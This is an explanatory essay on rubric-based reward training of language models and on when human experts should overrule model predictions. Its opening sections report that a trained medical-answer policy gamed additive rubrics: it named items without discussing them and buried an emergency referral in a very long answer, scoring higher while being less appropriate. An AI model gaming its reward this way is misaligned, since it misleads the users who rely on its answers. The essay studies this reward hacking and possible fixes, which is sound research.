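Better grading did not solve the problem. When a panel of three models judged medical answers with the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78%. On seven-point scales, they rated the trained policy 1.1 points higher for completeness but lower for factual correctness (by 0.9), relevance (1.1) and conciseness (2.9). The instructions for judging without the rubric explicitly favoured a short,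 accurate answer over a long list with several errors, so the result partly reflects what the researchers chose to value, though that choice less easily explains the drop in factual correctness.

The rubrics in this experiment came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 9% to criteria that depend on whether the content is true or on leaving something out. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench lean the same way but are more balanced, with shares of 76% and 23%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong.

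### Criteria that make up for each other

Adding up points can also rank an answer that omits the most important item above one that includes it. Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for recommending a doctor's visit today and 2 points each for asking the baby's age, mentioning fluids, explaining how to take a temperature and listing warning signs. An answer that recommends the visit and asks the age scores 7/13, or 54%. An answer that covers everything except the visit scores 8/13, or 62%.

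*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, reports this effect. The study trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the rubrics for individual conversations. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which check, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not get lost in a long text.

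The incentive to name items without discussing them was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point.

They then trained further policies, changing one thing at a time:

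| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
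| Whole rubric rewritten as one criterion | 36.9 | 33.5 |

In the grouped versions, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the fever example, one group could contain the visit and the baby's age, and another the remaining three criteria. The first answer still scores 7/13, but the second drops to 6/13. If criteria hold independently of each other, then

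value of meeting a criterion = weight of its group × probability that the rest of the group holds

For a group of three criteria worth 2 points each, meeting one adds 6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 points on average if the other two each hold 20% of the time, and 4.9 points if they each hold 90% of the time. If the criteria were summed instead, meeting one would add 2 points in both cases.

A failure clause describes something that voids the whole group, such as advice that delays urgent care. Grouping without rewriting recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the full method recovered 38%. The full method also raised appropriateness from 29.5 to 45.8 in a larger model. Giving critical criteria triple weight would have fixed the fever example, but it didn't help in training, perhaps because every easy addition still increased the reward.

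A language model judged appropriateness. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 agreement among physicians. Adding up criteria lowered appropriateness by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing.

### Other repairs

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on the same easily met criterion every time. In the last third of training with an eight-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised a stronger grader's score from 28.2 to 30.1 on difficult HealthBench questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on research questions. But the ordinary training runs had peaked at 31.2 and 67.5. Stopping them there would have worked better than dropout, provided the developer could afford to check progress with the stronger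 grader, which cost 20 times as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no second grader. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program measures how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric rewards. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

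Another approach repairs the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write bad answers that meet every criterion, and another revise the rubric to catch them. For example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia passes a rubric that checks only the name. On nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics favoured the better answer 77% of the time, against 70% for rubrics written in one go and 74% for the best competing method. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Language models played every role, but a physician could instead confirm whether a suspicious answer is bad.

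### Omissions, graders and sums

A weak grader accounts for a large part of the damage. With the same rubrics and the same way of adding them up, replacing the weak grader with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality, as judged without a rubric, from 2.3 to 1.0 points in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science.

Adding up criteria accounts for a bit more than a third of the fall in appropriateness in the September study. Changing only that step recovered about this much, whether or not the criteria were rewritten. The study attributes much of the rest to the sum across groups, which still lets a high score in one group make up for a low score in another. But its own results are evidence against this, because merging the whole rubric into one criterion left nothing to add up, and appropriateness still ended at 36.9, about 17 points below the untrained model.

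Grading errors probably explain some of those 17 points. After the model was trained with added-up criteria, a grader from the same family as the training grader passed its answers on nearly half of the physicians' criteria where a stronger grader did not, up from about a quarter before training.

Missing criteria probably explain another part. Under the original rubrics, the policy lost no points for recommending a needless high-risk test, because no criterion forbade it. With failure clauses, it lost 5.8 points for the same recommendation. Yet removing the clauses lowered appropriateness after training by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

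A language model made these omissions, not an expert. Neither study trained a policy on physician-written rubrics, so the damage from experts' own omissions remains unmeasured. The HealthBench weights suggest this damage would be smaller but not zero.

An expert who writes a rubric for training should therefore spend as much effort on what would ruin an answer as on what it should contain, and decide which criteria have no value unless they are met together. The expert should also read some of the policy's answers early in training. In the September study, appropriateness fell from 56 to 36 within the first 50 of 300 steps, but a developer tracking only coverage would have seen an improvement.

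## Experts who overrule a model case by case

An override applies an expert's judgment to a single case, unlike a rubric or an edit to a fitted model, which applies it to every later case. The expert can therefore use a fact that nobody foresaw. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the prediction.

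Meehl mostly supported formulas in the book that contains this example. He compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones and found that the statistical predictions usually did at least as well. Alur and colleagues quote his later remark that no other controversy in social science had produced so many different studies pointing so uniformly in one direction.

A formula can be more accurate overall than an expert who overrules it, even when broken legs exist, because experts also overrule it when there is no broken leg. Suppose a formula makes the right yes-or-no prediction in 80% of ordinary cases. In another 1% of cases, an expert knows a decisive fact that proves the formula wrong, and reversing those predictions raises overall accuracy by 1 percentage point. But the expert also reverses 5% of the predictions for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Accuracy in those cases drops from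 80% to 20%, which lowers overall accuracy by 5% × 0.6 = 3 points. The expert catches every broken leg but still lowers accuracy by 2 points on balance. Overruling the formula would improve accuracy only if the unfounded overrides made up less than about 1.7% of cases.

Overrides can therefore add private information, or they can bring back the bias and noise that the formula was supposed to remove. Several studies have measured which effect is larger.

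### Bail judges and a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm gives these judges a risk score for each defendant and recommends release or detention. The law allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before trial. The judges detained 12% of the low-risk defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it would have detained, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

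A judge may override the score only because they tolerate more or less risk. To separate risk tolerance from skill at predicting misconduct, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores. If the defendants the judge released had less misconduct, the judge must be better than the algorithm at predicting it.

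The comparison requires outcomes that nobody observed, because judges jailed some defendants whom the algorithm would have released. The researchers estimated these outcomes from differences between judges, who receive cases more or less at random and so see similar defendants. In an invented example, judges who release 70% of defendants below some risk score see misconduct in 12% of those released, judges who release 80% see 13%, and judges who release 90% see 14%. Extending this line to a release rate of 100% gives 15%, the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below that score. The results were similar when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for the rest.

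On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the score about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To find out what else set them apart, Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the recorded information. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so whatever they considered beyond the records was useful, while the worse judges did worse than theirs, so they were adding noise.

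Some of this noise came from judges' reactions to recent cases. After a worse judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges showed no such drop. In a survey, the worse judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, drug use and the ability to pay.

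This is strong evidence against giving every judge the same freedom to override. It is less useful for choosing which judges should have that freedom, because a court would first need to know whether judges who did well in one period also do well in the next.

### Call workers and a faulty score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies call workers who appear to do much better. They answer a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, the county showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, the system recommended an investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the inputs used to calculate the scores, often by replacing them with zeros. Most scores were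 still close to the correct value, but some were far off.

The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the system marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest.

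The investigations supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score in this range had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Opening a case is also a human judgment, not a measure of harm to a child, but it came after a home visit. The score still influenced the workers, who investigated more than half of the cases that the system had marked by mistake, compared with about 45% of cases overall.

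Both studies can be right because they tested different things. The judges were competing with an algorithm that worked as designed, so they could improve on it only with information from outside its inputs. The call workers were given a faulty score, and the fault itself was a reason to overrule it. They could see the correct records in the county's database and hear the caller, and they had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether the workers would have beaten a correct score.

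An organization that has to set one policy for both situations can weigh them by how common they are. Suppose overrides add 2 errors per 100 cases when the inputs are right and prevent 20 per 100 when the inputs are wrong. Allowing overrides then reduces total errors if more than 2/22, or about 9%, of cases have wrong inputs. If wrong inputs are rarer than that, the organization should allow overrides only when someone can point to the wrong input.

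### Two randomized field experiments

Neither study randomized what the decision makers saw. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) did so in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a study of first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, at which a judge decides whether to require cash bail. The judge saw a standard risk tool's recommendation in a random half of the cases.

Randomization also helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose that without the tool, 60 of every 100 people go free without cash bail and commit no new crime, and with the tool, 62 do. Since randomization gives both groups the same share of people who would stay out of trouble, we can infer that the tool must have spared two people in every 100 an unnecessary cash bail, without having to know which two.

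In interim data on 1,891 cases, seeing the tool's recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. The judge was clearly preferable to the tool if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release that leads to a new crime. At lower ratios, the data don't show which was better.

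The Wisconsin result may not contradict the bail study, because Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas the Wisconsin tool was stricter than the judge. Part of the tool's disadvantage may therefore come from its threshold rather than from worse predictions, and a county could change the threshold without changing the model.

In the other experiment, human experts hardly reacted to the model. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues worked with a selective American university on 19,545 applications. They trained two models on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Seeing the more favourable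 score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

These officers protected applicants from an arbitrary choice between models. But someone who ignores a score's errors may also be ignoring its useful information, and the experiment can't show whether these officers did, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

Discretion can also reduce or increase bias between groups. Lee and colleagues cite a later study of the Allegheny hotline in which workers' judgment narrowed the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20% to 9%. They also cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges replaced the recommended default with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

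### When a person and a model beat both alone

A team is worth having if its final decisions are more accurate than the person's and the model's. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when this happens for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that the team keeps any answer on which the person and the model agree, so only disagreements matter. The gain over the model is then

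team's accuracy − model's accuracy = share of cases with a correct override − share of cases with a wrong override

An override here is a case where the person and the model disagree and the person's answer is used. The team is more accurate than the model exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct, and more accurate than the person exactly when the person is right to give in to the model in more than half of the disagreements where they do so. Neither condition involves the overall accuracy of the person or the model.

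One of the paper's seven clinical examples shows how this works. Radiologists judged knee scans, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The table counts their first answers:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right at first | 958 | 223 |
| Radiologist wrong at first | 284 | 83 |

The radiologists and the AI were both wrong in only 83 of 1,548 cases, so a team that always knew which to believe would have been right 95% of the time. The actual team was right 77% of the time. The radiologists kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong, but also in 238 of the 284 cases in which they were wrong and the AI was right. Only 46% of these 440 overrides were correct, so the team did worse than the AI alone.

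Across all seven examples, the share of correct overrides, calculated from the published counts, separates the successes from the failures:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart rhythm, ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee, MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
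| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Clinicians and the AI together outperformed either alone only where the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern. On average, human-AI combinations showed performance gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better.

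In the four failures, clinicians appear to have held on to too many of their own mistakes. Campagner and colleagues instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong model erodes people's willingness to correct it. But by their own counts, the strong models did not suppress useful corrections. Clinicians who were right kept their answer against a wrong AI 85% to 91% of the time in those four studies, compared with 78% in the colitis study and 64% in the colorectal study, where the team succeeded. Holding on to mistakes does more harm when the model is stronger, because the clinician is wrong in more of the disagreements.

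Suppression may still occur in other settings. In all seven studies, the clinicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them more willing to defend their own. Five of the studies also used a simulated AI, and the other two, which had the largest gains, used real ones.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written statements were lies, and showed them predictions from a fictitious AI. The more confident the prediction, the further people moved away from it, especially when it classed the statement as a lie. Their changes either made the AI's judgments less accurate or had no effect on accuracy. Experts may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who strongly disagree with a model have information it lacks.

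### Testing whether an expert adds information

An expert whose overrides do harm may still know something useful. Suppose a model gives a large group of patients a 30% risk of bleeding, and 30% of them do bleed. A doctor agrees for most of them but puts the risk at 90% for one patient in five. Half of those flagged patients bleed, along with 25% of the others. The average squared error is then

model alone: 0.210

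doctor alone: 0.234

model, moved a third of the way towards the doctor: 0.202

The doctor is less accurate than the model, but the doctor's judgment still improves the model's predictions. Moving the model's risk estimate for the flagged patients a third of the way toward the doctor's raises it from 30% to 50%, which is their actual rate. A full override would raise it to 90%.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general formula. Let d be the second forecast minus the first and e the first forecast's error, meaning the forecast minus the outcome. Then

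best weight on the second forecast = −average(d × e) / average(d²)

largest reduction in squared error = average(d × e)² / average(d²)

In the example, average(d × e) is 0.2 × 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.024 and average(d²) is 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072, so the weight is 1/3 and the reduction is 0.008. A doctor who often disagrees with the model adds nothing if the disagreements are unrelated to the model's errors.

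Tiwari and colleagues tested this with language models as the second forecaster and markets, crowds or statistical models as the first. On 4,974 questions, the best language model alone had a 25% higher squared error than the existing forecasts after calibration, but a weighted combination that included the language models reduced the existing forecasts' error by 3.4%. When the language models saw the existing forecast before answering, the value they added fell by about half. If people behave the same way, experts should commit to a judgment before they see the model's.

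The shuffling test that Alur and colleagues applied to emergency-room doctors can detect only whether such information exists. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the results worse in 42 pairs, better in 2, and no different in the other 956. A ratio of 42 to 2 is very unlikely to be luck. But although the sample included 3,617 patients, the evidence comes from only those 44 pairs, which are too few to show which kinds of patients benefit from a doctor's opinion.

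The group's follow-up therefore used larger groups. Alur and colleagues sorted patients so that no simple decision tree could predict much more about the outcome within a group. Any remaining connection between the doctors' decisions and the outcomes is then something those trees can't supply. They prove that, apart from a small approximation error, using the expert's judgment within a group lowers the squared error by at least

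4 × (covariance of the expert's judgment and the outcome)²

For example, if doctors admit half of a group, and adverse outcomes occur in 60% of the admitted patients and 20% of the others, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 and the error falls by at least 0.04.

On 724 held-out real patients, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the squared error slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. The decisions were more informative in some of the seven groups than in others, so the researchers also looked at policies that consult doctors only in certain groups. One policy consulted them in a single group and admitted or discharged everyone in the other six.

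| | Doctors decide everything | Doctors decide in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made without a doctor | 0% | 86% |
| Patients needing hospital who were admitted | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| Other patients admitted needlessly | 77.0% | 53.6% |

The policy avoids many needless admissions, but it would not be acceptable because clinical guidelines require a rule to catch at least 99% of the patients who need hospital care. A simple count of errors makes the doctors' caution look like poor accuracy, but much of that caution reflects a reasonable view of which error is worse.

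### When the expert's answer is the error

All these tests need a correct answer for comparison, but experts sometimes supply a wrong one. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and in all these cases the model's answer was correct. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

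If the specialists had overruled the model, they would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Tests of this kind often contain errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks in which mistakes in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases examined.

The physicists could settle the disagreements by rechecking the calculations. A judge can't recheck a forecast about a defendant this way and has to rely more on the track record. Rechecking only the disagreements also misses any mistake that the specialist and the model share. A wrong answer key would corrupt human experts' scores on seed questions, just as it did the model's.

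### A rule for granting override rights

An organization can use these results to decide who may overrule a model, and in which cases. Experts would first record their judgments for a trial period without seeing the model's output. An analyst would then group cases that the model can't tell apart and check whether each expert's judgments predict the outcomes within each group. In groups where they do, the expert's judgment can enter the prediction with a fitted weight, like the one-third in the bleeding example. Otherwise, the model's recommendation should stand.

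Letting an expert replace the model's decision requires stronger evidence, and how much depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If both are equally harmful, more than half of the expert's overrides must be correct. In the pneumonia case, wrongly sending a patient home is 20 times as harmful as admitting one needlessly, so a doctor who admits patients against the model's advice needs to be right only about 5% of the time, while one who sends them home must be right about 95% of the time. A hospital could therefore let every doctor overrule the model to admit a patient, but let few or none overrule it to send one home. It should still keep count of the overrides to admit.

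Estimating the share of correct overrides takes many cases. If 60% of an expert's overrides are correct, an analyst needs roughly 150 of them with known outcomes for a good chance of showing that the true share is above one half. If 80% are correct, about 20 are enough. Few experts will have made 150 overrides of the same kind, so the organization will have to judge most experts partly by the record of the whole group.

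Anyone, whatever their track record, should be able to overrule the model by pointing to a wrong input or a decisive fact that it lacks. This covers broken-leg cases and the situation in which the call workers did well. The expert should write down the error or fact so that someone else can check it. If most of these claims prove false or irrelevant, the organization can narrow the exception. If the same problem keeps coming up, such as a treatment missing from the model's inputs for many patients, that is a reason to repair the model.

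Override records can mislead in the same way as the pneumonia records. If a doctor keeps an asthmatic in hospital against the model's advice and the patient survives, the override looks unnecessary. Alur and colleagues exclude such cases from their method. They consider the problem smaller for the patients with bleeding they studied, because a different specialist decided on treatment after admission and the hospital could see which discharged patients came back. Where the first decision provides the treatment, the organization could choose at random whether to follow the expert or the model in minor disagreements and compare the outcomes, but it can't do this when a patient's life may depend on the choice.
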